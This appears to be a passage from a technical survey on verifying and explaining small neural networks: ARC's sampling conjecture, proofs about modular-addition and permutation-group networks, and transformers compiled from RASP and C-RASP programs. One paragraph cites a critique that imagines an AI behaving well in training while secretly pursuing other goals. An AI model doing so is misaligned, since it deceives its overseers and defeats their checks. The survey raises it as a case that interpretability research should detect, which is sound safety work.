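Noticing that the last gate is an OR adds 1 bit, since it might have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so the surprise of the 256 outputs falls to 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits. The total is about 107 bits.

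The full explanation is that one half of the circuit negates the other. This requires 15 matches in the placement of the NOT gates and 7 between AND and OR gates. With the bit for the last gate, the total is 23 bits, which leaves nothing unexplained.

This also gives a test of when to stop looking for a better explanation. ARC built the top half of the circuit at random and derived the bottom half from it, so there should be no better one to find. For a network that has memorised unrelated facts, a lookup table may be the best explanation.

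ARC applied the method to a recurrent network with 10 parameters in *AlgZoo*, its collection of tiny trained networks released in January 2026. The network reads two numbers and should point to the smaller one. The difference between its two logits is piecewise linear, and for most inputs its sign is clearly right. For the rest, the answer would be right if two coefficients were equal, and they match to within about 1 part in 2,000. From this, without running the network on any examples, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. The explanation takes about 40 bits, 22 of them for the closely matched coefficients, and ARC considers it a full understanding of the network.

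The method soon became difficult to apply to larger networks. ARC believes it more or less understands a 32-parameter network that finds the second-largest of three numbers. The next network it studied closely has 432 parameters and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 hidden units compute. One unit, for example, stores the largest number seen before the most recent number. Most of the other 11 have too many connections to analyze in the same way, and ARC has not been able to use what it knows to produce a good estimate of the network's accuracy.

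The transformers that find the largest of four numbers have almost 20 times as many parameters as the recurrent network, yet there are useful proofs about them. One reason is that they apply a single softmax and are otherwise linear, while the recurrent network passes its state through a ReLU ten times. Another is that ARC sets a higher standard for the recurrent network, because it wants an estimate at least as accurate as random sampling gives for the same amount of computation. A random sample of 10,000 lists would usually give the recurrent network's accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points, while the cubic proof misses the transformers' true accuracy by 4.6 points.

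### Competing with random sampling

That standard has guided ARC's work since 2025. ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets out the conjecture behind it, the matching sampling principle. The conjecture is that every network has some explanation that can be used to estimate its average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. The estimate must be "mechanistic", meaning that it follows from the network's structure and never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones. ARC has no formal definition of the term.

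Sampling already measures average accuracy well, so the main benefit would be estimating the chance of rare failures. Suppose a failure requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Random testing would need about 10^18 samples to produce it once. If we knew the conditions were independent, we could estimate each probability from a million or so samples and multiply the three estimates. A proof of independence would be better still, but ARC's method would assume independence by default if nobody had found a connection.

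In May 2026, ARC reported its first clear success on neural networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method for untrained networks made only of ReLU layers with random weights. Starting from the known distribution of the inputs, the method estimates averages, variances and more complex correlations for each layer in turn. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it was more accurate than sampling across a wide range of compute limits, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It often took longer to run, because the researchers had not optimised the code for their hardware.

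The accompanying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), illustrates how bold the general conjecture is. If the conjecture is true, one could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the two strategies, without having them play.

Random networks are the easy case because they contain only structureless noise, which the default assumption describes well. Training creates structure that an explanation would have to account for, such as the rising attention scores in the network that finds the largest number. In a 2026 overview, an ARC researcher writes that the organisation does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem involving learned structure, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

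Even a method that worked on trained networks might explain the wrong things. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critique from 2025, raises the case of an AI that behaves well in training while secretly pursuing other goals. The explanation would have to include this secret pursuit, which contributes nothing to performance in training, without spending effort on countless other details that don't contribute either. In a 2026 reply, ARC's side says that ARC now has much clearer answers to most such questions, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

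In *Returning to ARC*, also from 2026, the organisation's executive director divides the programme into two bets. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance this will become clear within 6 to 12 months.

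## Modular addition and the multiplication of permutations

The transformers that find the largest of four numbers have no ReLU layers. Researchers have since tried compact proofs on networks that depend on a ReLU layer, using two tasks whose answers come from a finite table. In modular addition, the networks use continuous angles, and the proofs bound only the error of one layer. In the multiplication of permutations, many networks use a small, finite set of vectors, and the proofs guarantee near-perfect accuracy for about half of the networks.

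### Adding on a clock face

Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. Researchers usually replace the 12 with a prime number p, such as 59 or 113.

Networks that learn this task from part of the addition table often show grokking. They first memorise the training examples and fail on other pairs, then much later in training start getting the other pairs right, often suddenly. By then a network must have found a general method, which makes these networks attractive to reverse-engineer.

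Nanda and colleagues identified the first such method, the clock algorithm, in 2023:

1. The network gives each number a an angle ωa, where ω = 2πk/p and k is a whole number called the frequency. It stores the cosine and sine of this angle.
2. By multiplying the cosines and sines for a and b, it obtains the cosine and sine of the combined angle, ω(a + b).
3. For each candidate answer c, the logit is cos(ω(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

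With p = 12 and k = 1, the number 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The angles add up to 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of 2.

With a single frequency and p = 59, the correct answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores cos(6.1°), or 0.994, whichever frequency the network uses. Networks therefore combine several frequencies, because a wrong answer that scores close to the correct one at one frequency usually scores much lower at another. One network learned the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. If these are weighted equally, the correct answer scores 4 and the best wrong answer scores 1.9.

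Zhong and colleagues found an alternative, the pizza algorithm, later in 2023. According to *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), the clock algorithm adds the two angles, while the pizza algorithm adds the two points on the circle as vectors. Halfway between the points lies their average, whose direction corresponds to the angle ω(a + b)/2. The network then has to double this angle, and the resulting logit is

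|cos(ω(a − b)/2)| × cos(ω(a + b − c)).

The first factor is the algorithm's weakness. If the two points are on opposite sides of the circle, their average is at the centre and has no direction, so the factor is 0. The network then needs its other frequencies to find the answer.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both algorithms approximate the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and of 3 when divided by 5. The modulus 59 is prime, so it has no divisors like 3 and 5, but a neuron with frequency 15 repeats its response about every 59/15 = 3.93 numbers. If it responds strongly to a, it also responds strongly to a + 4 and a − 4. This description of the same networks is more discrete but only approximate,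 so a proof based on it would still have to bound the error.

### A ReLU layer as a numerical integral

Earlier work had run pizza networks on every pair and confirmed that they double the angle, but this didn't explain how they do it. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out the mechanism in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*. They trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, with attention fixed at one half for each of the two numbers, so that a layer of 512 ReLU units was the only nonlinear part. The networks were trained on 80% of the pairs and learned to answer all 3,481 correctly.

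Nearly every neuron works mainly at one frequency. Apart from the factor that depends on a − b, its input is proportional to cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ), where the phase φ differs from neuron to neuron. After the ReLU, the neuron changes the logit of each answer c in proportion to cos(ωc + 2φ). The output phase is almost exactly double the input phase, and the phases are spread roughly evenly around the circle. Yip and colleagues recognised the sum over such neurons as an approximation of an integral:

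∫ ReLU[cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(ωc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(ω(a + b − c)), with φ running from −π to π.

The left side sums the contributions of an imaginary layer with one neuron for every phase. The right side is two-thirds of the clock algorithm's logit. Each neuron receives half the angle, but the total depends on the full angle because the output phase changes twice as fast as the input phase.

To see why, let θ = ω(a + b)/2 + φ and Δ = ω(a + b − c). The second factor is then cos(2θ − Δ) = cos 2θ cos Δ + sin 2θ sin Δ. The sine term integrates to zero because ReLU(cos θ) is even in θ and sin 2θ is odd. The integral of ReLU(cos θ) cos 2θ is ⅔, so the result is ⅔ cos Δ.

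A real layer has finitely many neurons, on average 128 for each of this network's four frequencies. It therefore estimates the integral, which is the area under a curve, by adding up rectangles, one per neuron. The neuron's phase determines where to measure the curve, the value there is the rectangle's height, and the size of the neuron's weights determines the width.

### An error bound that covers every pair

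The rectangles approximate the curve well if it doesn't change much across each of them. Yip and colleagues split the ReLU into two terms, ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. The first term integrates to zero, so they bounded the error of the second, whose curve is never steeper than a slope of 2. At a distance d from the point where a rectangle's height matches the curve, the two therefore differ by at most 2d. Adding up this worst case over all the rectangles bounds the total error.

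Suppose there are 128 equal rectangles, each 0.049 wide and centred on its neuron's phase. Each contributes an error of at most 0.0012, so the total error is at most 0.15. The integral has an average magnitude of 0.85, which makes the relative error at most 18%. The trained network's phases and widths are less regular, so its bounds are looser.

This calculation uses only the phases and the weights. The limit on the slope is the same for every a, b and c, so one calculation covers all pairs and candidate answers. It takes time proportional to the number of parameters. The table gives the results for the main network. A relative error of 1 would be no better than assuming the integral is always zero.

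| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual relative error | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proven bound | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The bounds are non-vacuous, but they are more than ten times the actual errors, mainly because the proof does not account for cancellation. Where the curve rises through a rectangle, the rectangle is too tall on one side and too short on the other. These two errors nearly cancel, but the proof adds their sizes. Errors also partly cancel between regions with too many rectangles and neighbouring regions with too few. Yip and colleagues know that this happens but found no fast way to prove how much it reduces the total error. Compounding errors caused a similar but more severe problem for the networks that find the largest number.

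They repeated the analysis on 151 networks trained from different random seeds. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and its output, as the explanation requires. These 100 networks used 358 frequencies in total, counting each network's separately. For 295 of those, or 82%, the actual errors were all below 0.1, and the median proven bound for them was 47% of the integral's average size.

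### Why the bound doesn't prove that the sums are right

The bound applies to the trained weights but covers only how well part of the ReLU layer approximates an integral. It leaves out the linear half of the ReLU, the layer's constants and the connections that bypass the layer. A guarantee about the network's answers would have to bound those too.

Even without those terms, errors of the permitted size could change an answer. With each frequency rescaled so that the correct answer scores 1, as in the earlier example, the four bounds allow errors of about 0.45, 0.31, 0.34 and 0.31, or 1.4 in total for each logit. To guarantee the answer, the margin would have to exceed twice that total, or 2.8, but in that example it was 2.1.

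Yip and colleagues used this proof to test whether their explanation describes the layer with less computation than running it, and found that it does. They didn't need the proof to show that the networks add correctly, because running all 3,481 pairs is easy.

The omitted terms also matter. The clock formula explains 98% of the variation in the main network's logits, while the pizza formula explains only 86%, although the network is supposed to use the pizza algorithm. For the |x|/2 half of the ReLU alone, the clock formula explains 85% and the pizza formula 99%. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a weaker second frequency in most neurons, usually double the main one. This second frequency raises the correct answer's logit when the two points are nearly opposite, which is where the pizza algorithm fails. A proof about the pizza algorithm alone would not cover what the network does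 on these inputs, which are its hardest.

### Permutations and the corners of a triangle

A permutation rearranges a list, and multiplying two permutations means applying one after the other. If we swap the first two letters of ABC and then the last two, we get BCA. The opposite order gives CAB, so the order matters. The 120 permutations of five objects form a group called S5. A group is a set with a way of combining its members in which every member can be undone. Numbers under addition modulo 59 are another example. A network trained on S5 receives two permutations, so it has 14,400 possible inputs, and it has to choose their product from the 120 permutations.

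A representation assigns a matrix to each permutation, so that multiplying the matrices of two permutations gives the matrix of their product. For example, each of the six permutations of three objects corresponds to a rotation or reflection of an equilateral triangle with numbered corners, which a 2×2 matrix describes. This representation is irreducible, meaning it doesn't split into smaller ones. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations of a circle, and each frequency gives an irreducible representation.

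Each of the six matrices moves the three arrows from the centre of the triangle to its corners onto one another. With four objects, the arrows run from the centre of a tetrahedron to its corners, and with five, there are five evenly spaced arrows in four dimensions. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found such sets in the weights of trained networks. They call them ρ-sets, after the usual symbol for a representation.

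Their networks have one layer of 128 ReLU units and no attention. For S5, the part that uses the five arrows has a simple interpretation. Number the five positions in the list. The weights in effect attach a fixed value to each position, and for every pair of positions i and j there is at least one neuron that does the following:

1. From the permutation that acts first, it gets the value of the position to which j moves.
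2. From the permutation that acts second, it gets the value of the position whose contents move to i.
3. It subtracts the first value from the second and applies the ReLU.

If the product moves j to i, these are the same position, so the neuron outputs 0. A positive output therefore means that the product doesn't move j to i, and the neuron then lowers the logit of every permutation that does. It never lowers the logit of the correct permutation.

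Take three positions with values 1, 2 and 4, and suppose that both input permutations leave everything in place. The correct answer is to leave everything in place. For the candidate that swaps positions 1 and 2, the neuron for moving 1 to 2 outputs 2 − 1 = 1, and the neuron for moving 2 to 1 outputs 0. The full list is

| Candidate answer | Amount subtracted from its logit |
|---|---|
| Leave everything in place | 0 |
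| Swap positions 1 and 2 | 1 |
| Swap positions 2 and 3 | 2 |
| Swap positions 1 and 3 | 3 |
| Either rotation of all three | 3 |

The correct answer wins with a margin of 1.

### One input in place of 14,400

The margin is the same for the other 35 pairs of inputs. Changing the inputs only relabels the positions, so the same six amounts go to different candidates. If the inputs are x and y, with y acting first, the logit of a candidate z depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which leaves everything in place exactly when z is correct. Wu and colleagues call this property bi-equivariance.

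Trained networks combine several such circuits and one that tracks whether each permutation consists of an even or odd number of swaps. If each circuit has the symmetry, so does their sum. For S5, running the idealised model on one input therefore gives its margin on all 14,400 inputs.

Finite sets of points also exist for modular addition, but the smallest useful one modulo 59 has 59 points. A circuit with a neuron for every pair would need 3,481 neurons, but the networks that Yip and colleagues studied have 512. For S5, five arrows give only 25 pairs. This may be why modular addition leads to an approximate integral and S5 to an exact sum.

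### From the idealised model to the trained network

The trained weights follow this pattern only approximately, so a proof about the real network has to allow for the difference:

1. An automatic procedure labels each neuron with its representation and its vectors.
2. The verifier checks that the vectors form the required sets and builds an idealised model that follows the pattern exactly.
3. It runs the idealised model once to find the margin.
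4. For each of the 14,400 inputs, it bounds how much the trained network's logits can differ from the idealised ones, using the differences between the two sets of weights.
5. It counts the inputs on which the margin is too large for these differences to overturn.

The count gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the original network over all its inputs, apart from rounding error, which Wu and colleagues ignore. As with the proofs about the largest of four numbers, a wrong interpretation can only lower this minimum.

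The verifier took an average of 0.75 seconds per network, against 2.20 seconds for brute force. Step 4 still goes through every input, but doesn't compute all 120 logits for each one. The saving should grow for larger groups, since the verifier's time rises with the square of the number of permutations and brute force's with the cube. At this size, brute force is probably less work overall, because the verifier's time excludes the labelling. The labelling was fragile, so Wu and colleagues ran it several times per network and kept the labels that gave the best guarantee.

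Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks, whose true accuracy averaged 100%. Their guaranteed accuracy averaged 50.4%, because it was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the rest. The researchers inspected the networks and found that 55 fitted the explanation. The guaranteed accuracy of those 55 averaged 91.7%.

The other 45 networks did not fit the explanation, for one of two reasons. In some, the values attached to the positions varied between neurons, so the symmetry argument no longer applied. These networks tended to have larger weights and a higher loss, the quantity that training minimises, which suggests that training had reached a worse solution. In others, some pairs of vectors had no neuron. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum with fewer terms, much as the modular addition networks approximate an integral.

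The explanation fits some other groups less well. It failed for 48% of networks trained on the permutations of four objects, and for 78% of those trained on the 60 even permutations of five objects.

### Two earlier explanations of the same networks

Two teams had already reverse-engineered networks of this kind and reached different conclusions. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the networks multiply matrices. On their account, a network looks up the matrices of its two inputs and multiplies them in the ReLU layer. It then scores each candidate answer by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the product matrix times the inverse of the candidate's matrix, which is largest when the two matrices match. The clock algorithm is a special case in which the matrices are rotations.

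They had considerable evidence. In their main S5 network, two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits, and they could recover the matrix of the product from the ReLU layer's outputs. Removing the component for the more important representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) used the same setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case of the even-or-odd circuit, where the matrices are single numbers. They noticed that each permutation contributes one of only a few values to a neuron's input. In one of their examples, each of the two permutations contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, and the total is zero exactly when the product moves position 1 to position 5. The permutations that share a value form a coset,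 such as the 24 permutations that move 1 to 5. On this account, the network computes which cosets contain the product, which is enough to identify it.

This near-discreteness develops during grokking. Stander and colleagues followed one neuron whose values still varied widely within each coset after 100,000 training steps. By 130,000 steps, the variation within cosets had fallen to less than 0.001% of the neuron's total variation. When they removed the neurons without this pattern, 126 of their 128 S5 networks lost no accuracy.

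Wu and colleagues showed that both teams had described individual neurons correctly. Neurons built from a finite set of vectors have both properties, and any set of weights with both properties must come from such a set. But neither account fully explained how the neurons combine. Chughtai and colleagues didn't explain how the ReLUs would multiply matrices. The coset account specifies when a neuron's input should be zero but leaves much else unspecified, including how large the input is when it isn't zero.

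The newer explanation also answers Chughtai and colleagues' question of why networks learn one of the two four-dimensional representations of S5 much more often than the other. The one learned more often needs a set of at least 5 vectors, and the other needs at least 10, so a complete circuit takes 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

### Why a failed proof is weak evidence

Wu and colleagues also turned the coset explanation into a verifier, but the accuracy it could guarantee was 0% for every network. In the example they show, the verifier's idealised model had positive margins, but the possible difference between that model and the real network was far larger than those margins. They could not get a useful bound from the matrix explanation either.

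The earlier explanations may still be true, because a proof can fail even when the explanation behind it is correct. The explanation may be incomplete, so that the proof has to assume the worst about everything it leaves out, as seems to be the case with the coset explanation. Or the explanation may be adequate, but the proof may use needlessly pessimistic assumptions. No mechanical rule turns an informal explanation into a proof, and Wu and colleagues accept that some of their worst-case assumptions about cosets may have been stronger than necessary. They also built the verifier for the account they were arguing against, and someone more committed to that account might find a better verifier.

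A tight bound is much stronger evidence because it shows that the weights are close enough to the proposed pattern for the pattern to determine the network's answers. Wu and colleagues could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, which no earlier explanation had achieved. The failures also helped the researchers find networks that they had wrongly assumed they understood.

Experiments that alter a network have the opposite weakness, since several explanations may predict the same result. Stander and colleagues flipped the sign of the network's internal values for one permutation, and accuracy fell to 0%. Flipping the signs for both permutations left it at 100%. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value lowered the loss. These results fit the coset explanation. But Wu and colleagues got the same pattern from networks that add modulo 53, where the coset explanation can't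 be true. Because 53 is prime, that group has no smaller groups inside it from which to form useful cosets.

### Follow-ups in 2026

Wu and colleagues found the structure in trained networks. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that training produces much of it. Under the paper's assumptions, every neuron ends up using a single irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate, where the two differ), and its input and output weights align as Wu and colleagues observed. The theorem covers every finite group, but it assumes that each neuron squares its input instead of applying a ReLU and that the network trains on the complete multiplication table.

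It also describes idealised training rather than a particular set of weights, so it doesn't guarantee the accuracy of any actual trained network. He and colleagues describe how the neurons work together only for groups in which order doesn't matter, such as modular addition. For S5, the theorem covers each neuron separately, but the 45 networks that didn't fit Wu and colleagues' explanation went wrong in how the neurons combined.

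Another obstacle is that people have had to design each of these proofs by hand for a particular task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a general method. It starts from a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the activity in all of a model's layers with one shared list of features. The proof treats the features as if they acted separately and bounds the error this causes in each layer. Later layers can magnify that error.

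The researchers tried this on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. With an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounted for only about 30% of the total feature strength at a typical neuron, so treating features separately loses a lot. Penalising interactions during training raised this to 80% but increased the crosscoder's error in reconstructing the model's activity by 20%. The resulting bounds are non-vacuous for a single ReLU layer but vacuous for the whole model.

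## Transformers compiled from known programs

All the networks discussed so far were trained, so researchers had to discover the algorithm afterwards and then bound how far the weights deviate from it. Researchers can also write the program first and calculate weights that carry it out. The algorithm is then known, but it still takes some care to establish that the weights compute what the program does, and on which inputs.

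### RASP's operations

RASP, the language that Weiss and colleagues designed to mirror transformers, works on whole sequences at once. A program starts with the input tokens and their positions (0, 1, 2 and so on) and builds new sequences of the same length:

- An elementwise operation applies a function at each position separately, as a ReLU layer does.
- "Select" compares every pair of positions and records which positions each one should read. It plays the role of attention scores.
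- "Aggregate" gives each position the average of the values at the positions it selected, which is what attention does with its shares.

There are no loops that depend on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. This program computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
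```

For the input x, a, c, x, the first line gives 1, 0, 0, 1. The second line makes each position select itself and every position before it. The third averages the first line's values over the selected positions, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

Another operation, selector width, counts how many positions each position selects. If each position selects all the positions with the same token, the widths for "hello" are 1, 1, 2, 2, 1. A program of only a few lines can sort a list without duplicates. It counts how many numbers are smaller than each number, which gives that number's place in the sorted list, and then moves the number there with a second select and aggregate.

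### From program to weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights of a standard transformer without layer normalisation. The programmer also supplies a vocabulary and a maximum input length, so every variable has finitely many possible values, and the compiler works them out.

Each variable then gets its own directions in the residual stream. A numerical variable gets one direction, while a categorical variable, such as the current token, gets one for each possible value, with a 1 in the direction of the actual value and 0 in the others. The residual stream for the program above has 14 numbers. Twelve hold the input and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

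An elementwise operation on categories becomes a ReLU layer that works as a lookup table. For numerical variables, the layer assigns the input to a bucket around one of its possible values and outputs a fixed number for that bucket.

Tracr turns a selector into a table of attention scores, with 1 for a selected pair and 0 for any other. Softmax weights must sum to 1 even when no position is selected, so Tracr adds a marker at the start of the sequence with a score of ½. The marker gets the attention only when no other position is selected. Tracr then multiplies all the scores by 100, so that nearly all the attention goes to the positions with the highest score. To count selected positions, Tracr gives the marker a score of 1 and makes it the only position with a nonzero value. If w other positions are selected, the marker gets a share of 1/(1 + w), and a ReLU layer converts this into w.

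Not every RASP program compiles directly. RASP allows a selector such as "same token or same position", but adding the two score tables gives 1 to a position that meets one condition and 2 to a position that meets both. When the scores are multiplied by 100, positions that meet both conditions take nearly all the attention from those that meet only one. Lindner and colleagues prove that, apart from special cases, no other way of combining the scores fixes this, so the programmer has to rewrite the selector as a single condition on pairs of values.

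### What is guaranteed

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) write in *InterpBench* that Tracr's networks implement their programs "by construction". This is reasonable for an idealised model with hard attention and exact arithmetic. Each block carries out one operation, and the blocks don't interfere with each other because the variables have separate directions. By induction over the operations, the network computes the program, apart from any error in approximating numerical functions.

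The compiler's code might not follow the construction. Lindner and colleagues demonstrate the compiler on examples but don't prove its code correct. The construction can also contain mistakes, and a reader on the forum LessWrong found one in an earlier draft's method for combining selectors with "and".

The stored weights run with soft attention and rounded arithmetic, so a proof about them needs either an error bound or a check of every input. The check is easy for small programs. With two letters and a maximum length of three, there are only 14 inputs, and running them all shows whether the network matches the program, even if the compiler has bugs. The program itself must still be proved correct, because a wrong program compiles to a network that is wrong in the same way.

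### When a fixed gap stops being enough

The softmax leak limits how long an input a compiled selector can handle. If one position scores g higher than each of m others, the earlier formula gives a leak of ¼ when m = e^g / 3. The clean-up layer cannot remove a leak larger than this.

| Lead of the top score | Competitors at which the leak reaches ¼ |
|---|---|
| 5.7 | 100 |
| 10 | 7,300 |
| 50 | 1.7 × 10^21 |
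| 100 | 9 × 10^42 |

In Tracr, a selected position scores 100 higher than unselected ones. When no position qualifies, the marker scores 50 higher than the rest, which is still enough for any input that could exist. The first row uses the average difference between the highest and lowest scores that Veličković and colleagues measured in the heads of Gemma 2B. A selector with that lead would fail with about a hundred competing positions.

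A Tracr network's input length is therefore limited by the maximum set at compilation, not by the leak. The compiler gives each position its own direction in the residual stream, so the network can't represent a position beyond that maximum.

Rounding also matters, and it can help. Yang and colleagues point out in their *Cookbook* that soft attention equals hard attention exactly once e^(−g) rounds to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, this takes a lead g of about 87 or 104, depending on whether the hardware keeps the very smallest numbers. But rounding can also make different counts indistinguishable. The shares 1/(1 + w) for neighbouring values of w get closer together as w grows, and above roughly w = 1,500 some round to the same number in the standard 16-bit format.

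### Counting with exact shares

*Counting Like Transformers* (Yang and Chiang, 2024) avoids the leak by using a language, C-RASP, that never requires attention to pick out a particular position. Its variables are either true-or-false values or whole-number counts. A program can test which symbol is at a position, combine conditions with "and" and "not", and count how many positions so far meet a condition. It can also add, subtract and compare counts, take the smaller or larger of two, and choose between two counts depending on a condition.

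That is enough to check whether parentheses balance. The program counts the opening and closing parentheses so far and marks a violation wherever there are more closing ones. It accepts if the final counts are equal and the number of violations is zero. On the string)( it computes:

| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Closing so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
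| Violation | no | no | yes | no |
| Violations so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The final counts are equal, but there was one violation, so the program rejects the string.

To count, the compiled transformer sets all attention scores to zero. Softmax then gives every visible position exactly the same weight, so soft attention introduces no error that needs bounding. With a start marker before the input, the average at position i is the count divided by i + 1.

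Comparing two counts is harder because their difference has also shrunk by a factor of i + 1. But unequal whole numbers differ by at least 1, so a ReLU layer can turn every comparison into either 0.5/(i + 1) for true or −0.5/(i + 1) for false. The layer does the same to all the other values at that position. Since they now all have the same size, layer normalisation divides each by that size and leaves exactly 1 or −1. This erases the counts, but the construction no longer uses them.

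Yang and Chiang prove that every C-RASP program compiles in this way to a soft-attention transformer that agrees with it on every input, of any length. The number of layers is at most the nesting depth of the program's counts, which is two for the parentheses program. C-RASP is also equivalent to a temporal logic, a kind of language that software verifiers already use, so a proof about the program can draw on existing tools.

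The theorem assumes exact arithmetic and a layer normalisation that divides by the standard deviation alone. Common implementations add a small constant, often 0.00001, to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. At position 1,000 the values before normalisation are about ±0.0005, and with the constant they become about ±0.16 instead of ±1. Later counts would then weight positions unequally. Larger weights make this happen only on longer inputs but can't prevent it.

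In the opposite direction, Yang and Chiang prove that a C-RASP program can reproduce any masked soft-attention transformer that uses fixed-precision numbers and no position embeddings. The proof describes the network's internal numbers bit by bit, so the resulting program may be long or hard to read.

### What counting can't do

C-RASP doesn't seem able to check whether a string contains two a's in a row or whether two types of bracket nest properly. Yang and Chiang also suspect that it can't multiply whole numbers. They did not prove any of these limits, but each task seems to require information that counts don't capture, such as which symbol comes just before another.

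Looking something up in C-RASP is possible but inefficient. Suppose the input lists names with phone numbers and ends with the name of the person whose number is needed. Ordinary attention matches that name against the names in the list. Uniform attention averages over the whole list, so the known C-RASP method handles every possible query separately. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) proves that on a retrieval task of this kind, uniform-attention transformers must be exponentially wider than ordinary ones. Since trained transformers do a lot of retrieval, exact compilation leaves out much of what makes attention useful.

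### Simulating hard attention at every length

A theorem by Hahn explains why soft attention has difficulty selecting one position. If the weights don't depend on the input length n, the position embeddings stay bounded, and the other operations are smooth in a technical sense, then changing one input symbol changes any output by at most a constant times 1/n. Changing one parenthesis can make a balanced string unbalanced, so the gap between "accept" and "reject" must shrink towards zero as n grows. Yang and Chiang's construction avoids this limit because layer normalisation in its original form isn't smooth in this sense. The added constant makes it smooth, so the theorem applies again.

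One way around the theorem is to lower the temperature, the number that divides the attention scores, as inputs get longer. With n positions, a lead of 2 ln n after division keeps the leak below n × 1/n², or 1/n. At 10,000 positions, that lead is only about 18. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) tested the idea on a task in which pairs of cards compete for attention. The best fixed temperature for 8 cards began to fail at 48 cards, and the best one for 32 cards began to fail at 256. A temperature that fell with the logarithm of the number of competing pairs gave the right answer at every size tried, up to 364 cards. Lowering the temperature can't help when rounding has already put the scores in the wrong order.

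In *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, Yang and colleagues prove more general results. If the score falls by at least γ with each step away from the target, the leaks shrink with distance, and the total error is at most 4e^(−γ) times the largest value, however long the input. With γ = 3, this bound is just under 0.2 times the largest value, so the clean-up layer can remove the error. The range of scores must grow with the input length n, which requires either position embeddings that grow or a temperature that falls in proportion to 1/n.

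With either of these, they show that soft attention can simulate every transformer that uses hard attention to a single position and gets information about order only from masking. The simulation uses the same weights at every length and rounds values back to exact 0s and 1s after each step, so errors never build up. When hard attention averages over tied positions, the resulting values may not belong to a finite set, so there is nothing to round them to and the simulation is only approximate.

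More recent work relies on similar conditions. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) builds on C-RASP but scales attention scores by the logarithm of the input length. It also uses a step function that ReLU layers can only approximate, though to any desired accuracy for a given input length. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) extends a hard-attention construction to softmax attention, but only for inputs up to a length fixed in advance. A theorem about hard attention therefore establishes little about an ordinary transformer until someone checks how the transformer's attention scores behave as inputs get longer.

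### A transformer that solves logic puzzles

Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, compiled a much more ambitious algorithm into a transformer, a solver for the 3-SAT puzzles described earlier. The transformer writes out its reasoning one token at a time. It assumes a value for a variable, deduces what follows, and backtracks if it reaches a contradiction.

The deduction step suits attention. Suppose a clause is "a or not b or not d", and the solver has set a to false and b to true. The first two parts of the clause are false, so d must be false. The transformer stores the clause as a list of 0s and 1s that marks its three parts, and the current assignment as a list that marks everything not yet ruled out. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the number of parts that could still be true. Here the number is 1, which forces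 a deduction. A 0 would mean a contradiction. Attention scores are computed the same way, so one pass checks all the clauses at once.

Pan and colleagues prove that for any limit on the number of variables and clauses, some transformer with seven layers and five attention heads per layer solves every puzzle within that limit. The transformer's width depends on the number of variables. In the worst case, a puzzle with 20 variables could take 42 million steps, but in their tests none took more than about 485.

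Pan and colleagues then compiled a version for up to 20 variables and 88 clauses. It solved all 102,000 test puzzles. A third of these came in pairs, one solvable and one not, that differed by a single token. This is strong evidence that the error rate on such puzzles is below about 0.003%. It doesn't prove that the stored weights always give the right answer, since there are more than 10^56 puzzles with six variables alone. They note that softmax errors stop any fixed set of weights from handling ever larger puzzles.

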